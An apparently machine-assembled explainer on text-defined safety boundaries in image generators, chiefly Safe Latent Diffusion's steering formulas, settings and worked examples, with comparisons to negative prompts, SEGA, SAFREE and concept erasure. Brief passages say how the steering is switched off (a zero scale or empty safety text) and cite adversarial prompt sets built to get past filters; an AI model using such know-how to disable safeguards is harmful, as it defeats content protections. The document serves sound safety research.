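# Safety boundaries set by a single editable text description

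## What it means to set a safety boundary in one text

A text-to-image generator trained on unfiltered web data can produce violent, sexual or otherwise offensive images, sometimes even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. One way to limit this is to describe in ordinary words what the generator should not show. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) did this in *Safe Latent Diffusion* for Stable Diffusion, a freely available image generator. Their method steers each image, as it forms, away from whatever the text names. The default text begins "hate, harassment, violence, suffering" and lists twenty items, including nudity, blood, drug use, theft and weapons. They drew on the content policies of commercial generators such as OpenAI's DALL-E.

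A developer can see and change this text with one line of code. Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, the documentation page of a company that distributes AI models and software, gives the name of the property that holds it:

```
pipeline.safety_concept
```

Typing the name displays the current text, which in this version starts with "an image showing" and then lists the same twenty items. Assigning a new string to the name replaces the text. The program also attaches the current text to each image it returns, so a developer can check later which wording applied. Hugging Face has since deprecated the software. It still runs, but the company no longer tests it or accepts changes to it.

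### The definition and its three conditions

A safety description is a single text, whether a word list, a sentence or a written policy, that states what a system must not produce or let through. People must be able to read it and to change it without retraining the system. It must also be the only thing that sets the content boundary, with no second list or hidden set of categories determining what is prohibited.

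Safe Latent Diffusion clearly meets the first and third conditions. MindSpore Lab's *Safe Stable Diffusion* is a version of the same program for another machine-learning framework. Its source code changes the text only by storing a new string, which the next image request then uses.

The second condition holds only for the steering. The same code then runs a separate safety checker, an image classifier that replaces the finished picture with a black one if it detects unsuitable content. Editing the safety description does not change that classifier. Several numerical settings, which Schramowski and colleagues bundle into four strengths from weak to maximum, control how strongly the method steers away from what the text describes.

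People want an editable text because they disagree about what is inappropriate, and because the same people want different limits in different places. Schramowski and colleagues give the example of a professional artist and a four-year-old child. The range is wider outside image generation. A video-game forum may want to catch posts about cheating, which wouldn't matter to a shop that wants to catch fake reviews.

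Those last two cases come from OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced a guard model. Guard models label prompts, answers, posts or images as allowed or not allowed. OpenAI's takes a policy the developer wrote and the content to judge, and returns a verdict with its reasoning.

Such a policy can be long. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained guard models to judge the recorded behaviour of AI agents, programs that use tools on a person's behalf, under policies of 1 to 100 rules. Each policy is an ordered list of labelled rules, and the labels have no meaning outside that policy. The same tool call can therefore violate one policy and be acceptable under another. Even a policy of 100 rules counts as one safety description, as long as it is a single text that sets the whole boundary, so that an editor can read and change it in one place.

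*Jev-Guard* (2026) is a borderline case. It keeps its policies on content moderation, cybersecurity, privacy and legal compliance in an editable tree. A model first selects the policy that applies and then classifies the content under it. Each policy is readable and can be changed without retraining, so the selected policy fits the definition. The tree as a whole does not quite fit, because the outcome also depends on which policy the model selects. It selected the right one in 93.10% of test cases. In the rest, the relevant rule could go unused however well it was worded.

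### Boundaries that training puts in place

Other safety measures put the boundary in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, where nobody can read it or edit it directly.

Developers can filter the training data so that the model sees little or no prohibited material. Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation*, object that every new definition of "inappropriate" would require training a new model from scratch. Filtering may also achieve less than expected. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 rigorously filtered sexual material from its training data. Schramowski and colleagues tested the model on the sexual category of Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a benchmark of 4,703 real user prompts likely to yield inappropriate images. Their classifiers flagged 29% of its images, against 35% for version 1.4. This comparison doesn't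 isolate the effect of filtering, because version 2.0 also has a different text encoder. Training a finished model a little further to erase particular concepts takes less computation than training a new one, but a change of definition still requires another round of training.

A classifier with fixed categories has the boundary in its weights too. Its makers label thousands of examples according to a policy and train the classifier to reproduce the labels. The classifier "never actually sees the safety policy", as OpenAI puts it, so it learns the boundary from what the examples have in common. If the policy changes, someone has to retrain the classifier, usually on new labels. But OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its policy-reading model, and they are faster and cheaper to run.

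Refusals are the easiest case to confuse with a safety description. A chatbot declines certain requests because its training rewarded declining them. OpenAI now teaches its main reasoning models the wording of its safety policies during training, a method it calls deliberative alignment. These models have learned the content of a readable text, but editing that text later doesn't change the trained model, so the third condition isn't met.

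### How a diffusion model makes an image

Stable Diffusion generates pictures using a design from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). In training, a program mixes random noise into a picture and has a neural network predict the noise from the mixture. It then adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between the predicted and real noise. Over many pictures and noise levels, the network becomes good at telling noise from image.

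Generation starts from pure noise. At each step the network predicts the noise to remove from the unfinished image, called the noise estimate, and the program subtracts a small part of it. Removing all the noise at once is too hard, so the program repeats this step, typically around fifty times, until a picture remains. The word "latent" means that the network works on a compressed version of the image, which saves computation. A decoder expands the result into pixels at the end.

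The text encoder splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a list of numbers used to condition the image. Inside the noise-predicting network, a mechanism called cross-attention compares each region of the unfinished image with each token and mixes in the numbers of the tokens that match best. The network therefore estimates the noise in the same patch differently for "a red bicycle" than for "a bowl of soup".

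The safety description goes through the same text encoder as the user's prompt, so it has the same length limit. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses an encoder called CLIP, which accepts only a fixed number of tokens. MindSpore Lab's code cuts both prompts and safety descriptions at that limit, but it warns the user only when it cuts a prompt. Items added to the end of a long safety description can therefore have no effect, although the program still displays them as part of the text.

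The last piece is classifier-free guidance, which makes the image follow the prompt more closely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network both with and without a condition such as a class label or a prompt, by deleting the condition at random from some of the training examples. During generation the program asks this network for two noise estimates at every step and exaggerates the difference between them. In the notation of Safe Latent Diffusion, slightly simplified:

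guided estimate = ε(z) + s × [ε(z, p) − ε(z)]

Here z is the unfinished image, p is the prompt, ε(z, p) is the noise estimate made with the prompt, ε(z) is the estimate made with an empty prompt, and s is the guidance scale. *Generative Models* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that the prompt has no effect when s is 0, and that the formula returns the ordinary prompted estimate when s is 1. When s is above 1, the survey adds, the result goes past that estimate, further away from the unprompted one.

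Hugging Face's default guidance scale is 7.5. Suppose that at one point of the image the estimate is 0.10 without the prompt and 0.14 with it. Guidance multiplies the 0.04 difference by 7.5, so the guided estimate is 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.40. (Ho and Salimans write the formula with a weight w, where s = 1 + w, so a scale of 7.5 is a weight of 6.5.) Stronger guidance improves the quality of individual images but reduces the variety across them.

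The same arithmetic can push an image away from a text. A negative prompt is text that replaces the empty prompt in the formula. Because the formula exaggerates the difference from the text in that position, the image moves away from what the negative prompt names. Safe Latent Diffusion keeps the empty prompt and adds a third noise estimate, made with the safety description, to calculate a separate push away from that description.

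### Where the idea came from

Setting a safety boundary with a text description depends on the model having learned something from its training data that corresponds to words like "cruelty". Researchers first showed this kind of learning in language models.

In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) gave language models a passage, asked whether it contained, for example, a threat, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. They had not trained the models for this task. Across six kinds of objectionable language, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, agreed with the reference labels 87.3% of the time, while the smallest did no better than chance. The labels came from Perspective API, an automatic scoring service that only roughly matches human judgement, so the figure measures agreement with another machine. Even so, agreement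 rose with model size, which is hard to explain unless the larger models had picked up some notion of a threat or an insult.

Schick and colleagues then used that notion to change what the models wrote. They put a sentence before the text saying that what followed would contain the unwanted quality, then suppressed the next words that this sentence made more probable. The description could be as short as "racist" or "violent". The method works much like guidance in image models. In both, a program makes one prediction with the description and one without, and uses the difference to decide which way to steer.

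They also explained why a list of banned words does not do the same job. Models can write hateful sentences using only innocent words, and a ban also blocks words that have harmless uses. One widely used list included "tied up". Word lists have the same weakness with image prompts, since only 1.5% of the I2P prompts are toxic in their wording. A list catches only its own entries, whereas a safety description relies on the model to connect "violence" with pictures whose prompts never mention it.

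A second line of work came from the group that later built Safe Latent Diffusion. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) studied how the language model BERT represents phrases for actions. They found a single direction that separates acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, with "kill people" at the unacceptable end. Positions along it correlated well with people's answers in two user studies. The researchers cautioned that the direction reflects the views of the people who wrote the training text, probably mostly English speakers of this century, and does not show what is actually right.

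The same caution applies to images. An editor chooses the words of a safety description, but their effect depends on the model's training data, so the same text can set different boundaries in two models. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski and colleagues therefore recommend against removing all inappropriate material from training data, because a model can't be steered away from material it has never seen.

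The text's effect also depends on the model's text encoder. Brack and colleagues used the same default text as a negative prompt on eleven image models. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it cut the share of inappropriate images from 38% to 16%. On MultiFusion, which has the same image-making part but an encoder built on a stronger language model, the share fell from 31% to 6%, a much larger proportional drop.

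People can inspect the wording, but they have to measure its effect. It is not yet clear exactly how the text acts on an image, how much it removes, or whether rewriting it changes what the system blocks. Publishing the text lets users see what a system suppresses, but it may also help people get around the restrictions. Someone also has to hold the edit right, which is the authority and technical ability to change the safety description in a running system.

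## How Safe Latent Diffusion steers an image away from a description

Safe Latent Diffusion extends classifier-free guidance. At each step, the program estimates how the safety description would change the unfinished image, then pushes the image in the opposite direction. It pushes only the parts of the image where the user's prompt seems to lead towards the description. A few parameters control how it picks those parts, how hard it pushes and when it starts.

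### Three noise estimates

The network makes three noise estimates for the same unfinished image z:

- ε(z), with an empty prompt
- ε(z, p), with the user's prompt p
- ε(z, S), with the safety description S

Ordinary guidance needs only ε(z) and ε(z, p), so the extra estimate adds about half again to the network's work. Schramowski and colleagues combine the three like this:

guided estimate = ε(z) + s × [ε(z, p) − ε(z) − γ]

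Here s is the guidance scale, as before, and γ (gamma) is the safety guidance. If γ is zero, this is ordinary classifier-free guidance. Because γ is inside the brackets, s multiplies it too, so a user who raises s to make the image follow the prompt more closely also strengthens the push away from the safety description.

The safety guidance is:

γ = μ × [ε(z, S) − ε(z)]

The difference in brackets is the change that the safety description makes to the noise estimate. The factor μ (mu) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of that change the program subtracts.

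The text encoder processes the safety description as one string, so all twenty items in the default text share a single noise estimate, ε(z, S). A developer can add or delete words, or change the numerical settings for the whole list, but can't set one strength for "child abuse" and another for "nudity".

One noise estimate may also fit twenty kinds of content poorly. *When Safety Collides* (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of several categories of harm by subtracting the noise estimate made with the prompt from the one made with the harmful category. The directions differed between categories for every prompt and stage of generation examined. A single direction is therefore unlikely to point directly away from every item on a long list. The evidence is a plot of the directions reduced to three dimensions, so it doesn't show how much less effective a combined description is.

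### Choosing where to push

The compressed image is a grid of thousands of numbers, called elements, and each has its own noise estimate. If the program subtracted the safety description's full effect from every element, it would alter even a harmless picture of a teapot. It therefore calculates μ separately for each element:

φ = s_S × [ε(z, p) − ε(z, S)]

μ = min(1, |φ|) where ε(z, p) − ε(z, S) < λ

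μ = 0 everywhere else

The threshold is λ (lambda), and s_S is the safety guidance scale. φ (phi) is s_S times the gap between the prompt's estimate and the safety description's estimate. The vertical bars remove the sign of φ, and "min" takes the smaller of the two values, so μ never exceeds 1.

At each element, the program compares the prompt's estimate with the safety description's. If the prompt's estimate is lower, or higher by less than λ, the program treats the prompt as leading towards the prohibited content and applies the push. If it is higher by λ or more, the program treats the prompt as leading elsewhere and does not apply the push.

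The published paper has max(1, |φ|) where the formula above has min(1, |φ|). This is almost certainly a misprint. With max, μ would never be below 1 and would often be far larger. Only min fits the surrounding text, where Schramowski and colleagues write that they clip the factor to avoid visible flaws in the image and that a larger s_S only raises more values to 1.

The released code also caps the factor at 1. *diffusers 源码解析(五十)* reproduces the source code of diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, with comments in Chinese. The line that calculates the factor ends with `max=1.0`, which sets this limit.

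### Two elements worked by hand

This example has two elements, a guidance scale of 7.5, s_S = 1000 and λ = 0.01, and it omits momentum for now. For both elements, the estimate is 0.10 with the empty prompt and 0.30 with the user's prompt, so ordinary guidance would give 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.20 = 1.60.

In one element, the estimate made with the safety description is 0.34:

- The gap is 0.30 − 0.34 = −0.04, which is below 0.01, so the program applies the push.
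- φ = 1000 × (−0.04) = −40. Its size is 40, which the cap reduces to 1, so μ = 1.
- γ = 1 × (0.34 − 0.10) = 0.24.
- The guided estimate is 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.20 − 0.24) = −0.20.

The prompt and the safety description both raise this estimate, and the description raises it more. Safety guidance lowers the result from 1.60 to −0.20.

In the other element, the estimate made with the safety description is 0.25. The gap is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05, which is above the threshold, so μ and γ are both zero and the result stays at 1.60.

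The misprinted formula would give absurd values here. For the element with the estimate of 0.34, μ would be 40 and γ would be 9.6, so the guided estimate would be about −70. The noise the network is trained to predict rarely falls outside the range from −4 to 4.

The threshold test only roughly identifies where the prompt leads towards the description, because its result depends on the sign of the numbers. If every sign in the element that changed were reversed, the three estimates would be −0.10, −0.30 and −0.34. The prompt and the safety description would still shift the estimate in the same direction, and the description would still shift it further. But the gap would now be +0.04, which is above the threshold, so the program would not steer that element away from the description. A higher λ catches more of these elements but also alters others that have little to do with the description.

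### Warm-up and momentum

Two further mechanisms control the timing. The first is the warm-up, δ (delta), the number of steps before the program applies any safety guidance. Early steps settle the overall composition, so strong guidance at that stage could change the whole picture. Starting later limits the changes to finer detail. Schramowski and colleagues recommend 5 to 20 warm-up steps, and never more than half of the total.

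Momentum strengthens the push on elements that the program keeps pushing in the same direction. The program stores a running value ν (nu) for each element, starting at zero, and adds part of it to the safety guidance:

γ = μ × [ε(z, S) − ε(z)] + s_m × ν

next ν = β_m × ν + (1 − β_m) × γ

The momentum scale s_m sets how much of the momentum ν the program adds, and β_m sets how much of the old ν it carries into the next step. A high β_m therefore makes ν change slowly.

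In the element that fell to −0.20, γ was 0.24 without momentum. If its three estimates stayed the same at every step, which real ones would not, then with s_m = 0.3 and β_m = 0.4, γ would be 0.24 at the first step and 0.283 at the second, and would level off near 0.343, which is 0.24 divided by 1 − 0.3. With s_m = 0.5, it would level off at 0.48, twice its value without momentum. Momentum can therefore take γ beyond what the cap on μ would otherwise allow. If an element stops meeting the threshold test, μ drops to zero, but the stored ν still adds to γ for a few more steps as it fades.

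The program builds up ν during the warm-up, before it starts applying γ to the image. In the example, ten warm-up steps would bring γ almost to its limit, so the push would begin at nearly full strength. Schramowski and colleagues added momentum mainly for prohibited content that fills much of the picture, especially if that content took shape during the warm-up.

### Four strengths

The paper bundles these numbers into four settings:

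| Setting | Warm-up δ (steps) | Scale s_S | Threshold λ | Momentum scale s_m | Momentum carried over β_m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0.0 | 0.0 | not used |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The Weak setting usually removes superficial splashes of blood, but more severe injuries need a stronger setting. Weak may also suppress nudity in plainly pornographic images but leave a nude in an oil painting. Medium tended to put the figure in bikini-like clothing, and Strong and Max added progressively more, such as a dress. These observations come from example images, but the share of images that the researchers' classifiers flagged on I2P also fell with each stronger setting.

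Schramowski and colleagues call the threshold the most important setting. They recommend keeping it between 0 and 0.03, because the method relies on the model's rough representation of what is inappropriate. The scale s_S matters less once it is large. At 1,000, a gap of 0.001 brings μ to its cap, and at 5,000 a gap of 0.0002 is enough.

The Max setting uses values well outside the recommended ranges. With λ at 1.0, almost every element passes the threshold test, and with s_S at 5,000, almost every μ is 1. The steering is then barely selective, and the images often change about as much as they would with an ordinary negative prompt.

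The researchers say that strong enough settings can remove inappropriate content entirely, but the image then differs much more from what the prompt would otherwise have produced. They suggest this may be acceptable for sensitive uses, such as those involving children, and recommend also running the separate safety checker in those cases.

### The same text with different numbers

The program steers away from what the text describes, with a strength set by the numbers. Someone who reads "nudity" in the safety description therefore can't tell whether the system will produce a painted nude. With the same text, it may well do so at Weak and will probably add clothes at Strong.

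In the worked example, the element with a safety estimate of 0.25 had a result of 1.60 at λ = 0.01. Under the Max setting's threshold of 1.0, the same element passes the test, so γ becomes 0.15 and the result falls to 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.20 − 0.15) = 0.475, even without momentum.

Two developers who use the default text at the Weak setting could set different boundaries and get different images, because the paper gives Weak a scale of 200 and the source code in *diffusers 源码解析(五十)* gives it a scale of 20. The 20 may be a typing error, since the paper recommends values from 100 to 3,000. In the element with a safety estimate of 0.34, the paper's Weak setting brings μ to 1 and the guided estimate to −0.20. With a scale of 20, μ is only 0.8 and the guided estimate is 0.16.

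A developer can switch the method off without changing the text description. According to the instructions Schramowski and colleagues published with their code, setting the safety guidance scale to 0 produces the same image as the original Stable Diffusion. The `safety_concept` property would still display all twenty items.

The number of generation steps also affects how long safety guidance is applied. The Weak setting starts guidance after a 15-step warm-up, which leaves 35 of the usual 50 steps. If a developer cuts the total to 20 to save time, only 5 remain. With 15 steps or fewer, the program would never apply guidance.

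To know where the boundary lies, a reader therefore needs the text, the model, the five numbers in the table, the guidance scale and the number of steps. The researchers urge publishing the suppressed content, but that would disclose only the text.

### The software

The program doesn't check the text a developer assigns to `safety_concept`, so it accepts a misspelling or an empty string. If the user has not supplied a negative prompt, an empty string turns the steering off, because the estimates ε(z, S) and ε(z) are then the same and the difference to be subtracted is zero.

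Hugging Face's version puts the words "an image showing" in front of the paper's list. The text encoder processes these words with the rest, so they also affect the noise estimate, though probably not by much. When repeating an experiment, it is safer to copy the text from the running program than from the paper.

The safety description stays in place from one image to the next until someone replaces it, but the developer can pass the numbers as arguments with each request. If the developer supplies none, the program uses Medium. Two users of the same service could therefore share one safety description and still get different strengths.

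Each image comes with a field called `applied_safety_concept`, which records the text used for safety guidance. The field is empty if the developer disabled guidance, so it is more informative than the `safety_concept` property, which displays the text even when nothing uses it. The result doesn't include the threshold, the scale or the other numerical settings, so a developer can't tell from it whether the program ran at Weak or Max. A developer who wants an audit trail has to log those settings separately.

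The result also includes a record of what the separate safety checker did. The checker compares the finished picture with seventeen concepts and flags the picture if it is too similar to any of them. A match with one of three additional concepts makes the checker slightly stricter about the seventeen. The software stores all of these concepts as numbers, so a developer can't read or reword them as they can the safety description. When the checker replaces a picture with a black one, the developer can still see the original in the `unsafe_images` field.

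Hugging Face no longer tests the Safe Latent Diffusion software, so building a new product on it is risky. The company advises users who have trouble to reinstall the last version of the library that supported it. The page for the researchers' public demonstration on Hugging Face shows a build error. The method is still included in other software, such as the evaluation toolkit eval-learn, whose documentation page *SLD* lists it as a technique that needs no fine-tuning.

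The diffusers library is still changing quickly. Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reposts Hugging Face's announcements, lists three releases in October 2026. In one of them, Hugging Face removed code it had already deprecated and advised users of older integrations to check what was gone before upgrading. A developer who still depends on Safe Stable Diffusion would be safer staying on a version they have tested.

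The method also doesn't fit some newer image models. Releasebot describes a version of Bria Fibo 2.0, an image generator and editor, that finishes in four steps without classifier-free guidance. Safe Latent Diffusion adds its push to the difference between the estimates with and without the prompt, which such a model doesn't use. The Medium setting's ten-step warm-up would also be longer than the model's four-step process.

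## Negative prompts and other ways to use the same text

A developer can also use a safety description as a negative prompt, as Brack and colleagues did in their comparison of eleven image models. The program puts the description where classifier-free guidance normally has the empty prompt:

guided estimate = ε(z, S) + s × [ε(z, p) − ε(z, S)]

This needs two noise estimates per step, where safety guidance needs three. It has no threshold, warm-up or momentum.

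Here is what it does to the two elements from the earlier example, where the guidance scale s is 7.5 and the estimates are 0.10 with the empty prompt and 0.30 with the user's prompt:

| Estimate with the safety description | Ordinary guidance | Safety guidance | Negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 1.60 | −0.20 | 0.34 + 7.5 × (0.30 − 0.34) = 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0.25 + 7.5 × (0.30 − 0.25) = 0.625 |

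The negative prompt changes even the second element, which safety guidance leaves alone. Rearranging the formula shows why:

guided estimate = ordinary guidance − (s − 1) × [ε(z, S) − ε(z)]

At a scale of 7.5, the negative prompt subtracts 6.5 times the description's effect from every element, whether or not the user's prompt leads towards prohibited content, so an element keeps its ordinary value only if the description has no effect on it.

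Safety guidance with μ at 1 subtracts 7.5 times the same effect, which explains why the Max setting changes images about as much as a negative prompt does.

Schramowski and colleagues point out that people use negative prompts for their own purposes, such as avoiding blurry pictures or extra objects, and the formula has room for only one. A service that fills it with a safety description therefore prevents users from setting their own. The service could join the two texts, but they would then share one noise estimate and the text encoder's length limit. Safe Latent Diffusion avoids this conflict by using a third noise estimate for the safety description.

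### When a negative prompt takes effect

A negative prompt acts later than an ordinary one. In *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the delay in Stable Diffusion 2 with 30 generation steps. They recorded cross-attention scores, which show where in the image the network matches each word. The scores for "glasses" settled on a woman's face within the first four steps when the word was in the user's prompt, but took until the eighth step when it was in the negative prompt.

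The delay occurs because the network makes its two estimates separately at each step, and the program combines them only by subtracting one from the other. The estimate for "glasses" contains no information about a woman, so it can apply to the right part of the unfinished image only after the user's prompt has produced something like a face there.

To measure this more generally, Ban and colleagues divided the attention strength of the negative word by that of the most closely related word in the user's prompt. They averaged the ratio over ten prompt pairs and ten random starting points. For nouns, the ratio peaked around step 5 and then fell as the object disappeared. For adjectives such as "rusty", it levelled off around step 10, because an object has to appear in the image before it can look rusty.

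Removal seems to work by cancellation. The negative prompt's estimate and the ordinary estimate contain the unwanted object in the same place, so subtracting one from the other removes it. This requires good timing. In one successful case, the negative prompt's attention reached a potted plant between steps 4 and 7. In a failed case, it reached the plant at step 8, when the plant was almost finished, and changed only small details. Negative prompts started after step 11 removed no objects.

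Starting too early causes a different problem. Ban and colleagues applied "glasses" as a negative prompt for only the first three steps, to an image that would not otherwise have contained glasses. The finished picture had glasses in it. They call this reverse activation and explain it in two parts:

- **The negative prompt provokes a correction.** With no glasses to cancel, the subtraction pushes the image into an unnatural state, the opposite of glasses. The network has learned what natural images look like, so its ordinary estimate begins to pull back, which means towards glasses. Ban and colleagues measured this pull on five prompt pairs, and it was stronger with the negative prompt than without it.
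- **The correction outlasts its cause.** Noise estimates at neighbouring steps are very similar, with a cosine similarity of up to 99.5% during the first 25 steps. When the program withdraws the negative prompt, the pull towards glasses continues and nothing opposes it any more.

The object appears only if the program withdraws the negative prompt. A safety description that stays in place for the whole process should not make the things it names appear in this way, although it can still disturb the layout of the picture in the early steps.

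Ban and colleagues therefore suggest using negative prompts only from step 5 to step 15. They tested this on prompts from six datasets, trying to remove an object that had appeared in the original image, and used the vision model GPT-4V to judge the results. Negative prompts applied at every step removed the object in about 63% of cases, so more than a third of the attempts to remove one named, everyday object failed. Limiting them to the middle steps lowered the removal rate to about 54%. (The paper's caption labels these two columns the other way round, but the ratios printed beside them fit only this reading.) But GPT-4V rated the limited version closer to the original image about 83% of the time.

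If the proportions in these timings hold for a 50-step run of Safe Latent Diffusion, the useful time to end its warm-up is between about step 8 and step 18. The Medium setting starts after 10 steps, within that range. Weak starts after 15, which leaves little time before the main shapes are fixed. This is consistent with Weak removing blood splatters but not serious injuries. The comparison is rough because the models differ and Ban and colleagues tested single words, not a list of twenty.

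### Several texts with separate strengths

*SEGA* (2023), short for semantic guidance, lets a developer treat one item on the list more strictly than another. It accepts several texts, each with its own direction (towards or away), strength, threshold and warm-up. The program makes a noise estimate for each text and adds up the resulting pushes.

It also chooses the elements without using the user's prompt. It keeps only those where the description changes the empty-prompt estimate the most, in either direction. Using 1% to 5% of the elements was usually enough, though changing the style of a whole picture took about 10%.

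In the worked example, the description's effects are 0.24 and 0.15. With a cut-off of 0.20 and a strength of 5, SEGA would change only the first element, from 1.60 to 1.60 − 5 × 0.24 = 0.40. Reversing all the signs would only reverse the sign of the result, so SEGA, unlike Safe Latent Diffusion, does not miss elements because of their arbitrary signs. But it never checks whether the prompt is leading towards the unwanted content, so it also alters harmless pictures.

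Because each text affects few elements, several can work at once without much interference. In a user study, SEGA added glasses, a smile, curls and a beard to the same face, and all four appeared in 91% of 55 images. A second combination, which included removing a smile, succeeded in 76% of 45 images.

The researchers also steered two models away from the concepts in Safe Latent Diffusion's list, using settings chosen to resemble its Strong configuration. The share of I2P images that the classifiers flagged fell from 38% to 11% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 38% to 15% on DeepFloyd-IF, which works on pixels instead of a compressed image.

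All the texts stay editable, and a change takes effect with the next image. But each text needs its own noise estimate, so splitting the default list into twenty texts would raise the number of estimates per step from 3 to 22. An editor would also have to keep track of twenty sets of numbers, and the boundary would no longer be a single text.

### Changing the prompt instead of the image

*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses the unsafe terms before image generation begins. The user chooses these terms, such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography" for nudity. The text encoder turns each term into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a direction in a space with many dimensions. Together the embeddings span a subspace, which is the set of all directions that combinations of them can produce.

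The program then looks for the words in the user's prompt that lead towards this subspace:

1. It leaves out one token and averages the embeddings of the others.
2. It measures how far this average lies from the unsafe subspace.
3. It repeats this for every token. If leaving out a token puts the rest of the prompt unusually far from the subspace (more than 1% beyond the average for the other tokens), the program flags that token.
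4. It removes from each flagged token the part that lies in the unsafe subspace and leaves the other tokens alone.

In a two-dimensional example of the last step, the unsafe direction is the horizontal axis and a flagged token is at (3, 4), so the program moves it to (0, 4). The token keeps any meaning that does not overlap with the unsafe terms. A further calculation keeps the result within the range of meanings in the original prompt, because strange embeddings produce poor pictures.

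The program uses the altered prompt for the early steps, then switches back to the original. The switch comes later when the projection has changed the prompt more, but with the published settings it always comes between about step 5 and step 9. Yoon and colleagues also weaken some of the broad, low-frequency features in the unfinished image that the altered prompt would otherwise strengthen.

The terms remain fully editable. For example, Yoon and colleagues say that someone with post-traumatic stress disorder who finds skyscrapers or deep-sea scenes distressing could add them to the list. Each term also keeps its own direction instead of sharing one with the others.

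In their tests with nudity as the target, SAFREE did better than Safe Latent Diffusion's Max setting. On P4D, a set of prompts that researchers optimised to get past safety measures, 38% of attempts still produced nudity with SAFREE, compared with 74% with Max and 99% with no protection. SAFREE's images for ordinary prompts also matched the text better than Max's did. SAFREE was less effective on MMA-Diffusion, another set of adversarial prompts, where 59% of attempts still succeeded.

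### The same list as a penalty

*Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP* (Becker, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) uses the twenty-item list from Safe Latent Diffusion, preceded by "an image showing", to score images. Its model, Latent-CLIP, measures how well a compressed image matches a text without decoding the image into pixels. The better an image matches the safety description, the larger the penalty.

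The program generates an image, calculates the penalty, and works out how to alter the starting noise to reduce the penalty. It repeats this 50 times. Neither the user's prompt nor the image generator changes.

Becker and colleagues tested this on SDXL-Turbo, which can make a picture in a single step. On I2P, the share of flagged images fell from 32% to 16%, or to 19% with an ordinary CLIP model working on decoded pictures. Beside these results, they list 13% for Safe Latent Diffusion. That number matches the Strong setting on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a different model that started at 39%, so it is weak evidence about which method works better.

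The text can be edited here too. In another experiment, Becker and colleagues shortened it to "an image showing sexual, nudity". With this text and the larger version of Latent-CLIP, the share of explicit images for the prompt "Asian body" fell from 75% to 10%.

The method is slow, however. In the paper's timing tests, 50 rounds took about 9 seconds, compared with 0.12 seconds for an ordinary SDXL-Turbo image. Latent-CLIP also works with only one kind of compressed image. A generator with a different compression scheme needs a newly trained version, and training the larger Latent-CLIP model took about four days on 256 high-end processors.

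### Erasing a concept from the weights

Erasure methods also start from a text, but they use it once. The best known is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023. A developer names a concept c, and the method trains a copy of the network to respond to that name with the opposite of what it means. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives the target for training, here in the notation used above:

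target for ε(z, c) = ε(z) − η × [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

The estimates on the right come from the original, unchanged network, and η (eta) sets the strength. If the original gives 0.10 with the empty prompt and 0.34 with the concept, then at η = 1 the target is 0.10 − (0.34 − 0.10) = −0.14. After training, which needs no example pictures, a prompt that names the concept steers the image away from that concept.

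ESD has two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the text enters, and suits concepts that depend on particular words, such as an artist's name. ESD-u changes the other layers and suits content such as nudity, which can appear even when no one asks for it. ESD-x can be quite weak. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) used it to try to stop Stable Diffusion 1.4 from writing offensive words inside images, but the method barely reduced them at any learning rate tested.

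Unified Concept Editing (UCE) requires no training run. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) explains that UCE solves an equation for new cross-attention weights. With these weights, the embedding of the erased concept produces the output of a chosen replacement, and the concepts on a second list keep their old outputs as far as possible.

Yoon and colleagues timed these methods on one graphics processor, with nudity as the concept to remove and 100 generation steps:

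| Method | Time to apply a new text | Time per image | Share of the model changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | about 4,500 seconds | 6.78 seconds | 94.65% |
| UCE | about 1 second | 6.78 seconds | 2.23% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (Max) | none | 9.82 seconds | 0% |
| SAFREE | none | 9.85 seconds | 0% |

ESD takes time to train but adds none when generating images. It saves about 3 seconds per image compared with Safe Latent Diffusion, so it makes up for its training time after roughly 1,500 images. A busy service whose safety rule doesn't change might reasonably prefer it.

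Changing the rule is the difficult part. Deleting a word from the developer's notes does not bring the concept back, so someone has to return to a saved copy of the original model. Adding a word requires another edit. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) covers how these edits interfere with one another as requests accumulate. In its experiments, each new ESD-x request took 200 rounds of training. UCE makes each edit so quick that the delay hardly matters, but the boundary is still in the weights.

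Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions*, keep the image model unchanged and train a single list of numbers, which the program adds to the embedding of every prompt. The words used in training determine the direction in which the list shifts each embedding, but the running system doesn't contain those words. A developer can remove the list or combine several lists without retraining, but must train a new list to change the wording.

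### Letting a model write the negative prompt

A fixed negative prompt changes even images that contain nothing objectionable, and whoever writes it has to think in advance of everything it should exclude. *Dynamic VLM-Guided Negative Prompting for Diffusion Models* (Chang, Kim and Choi, 2025) uses a vision-language model, which takes images as input and answers in text, to write the negative prompt while the image is being generated.

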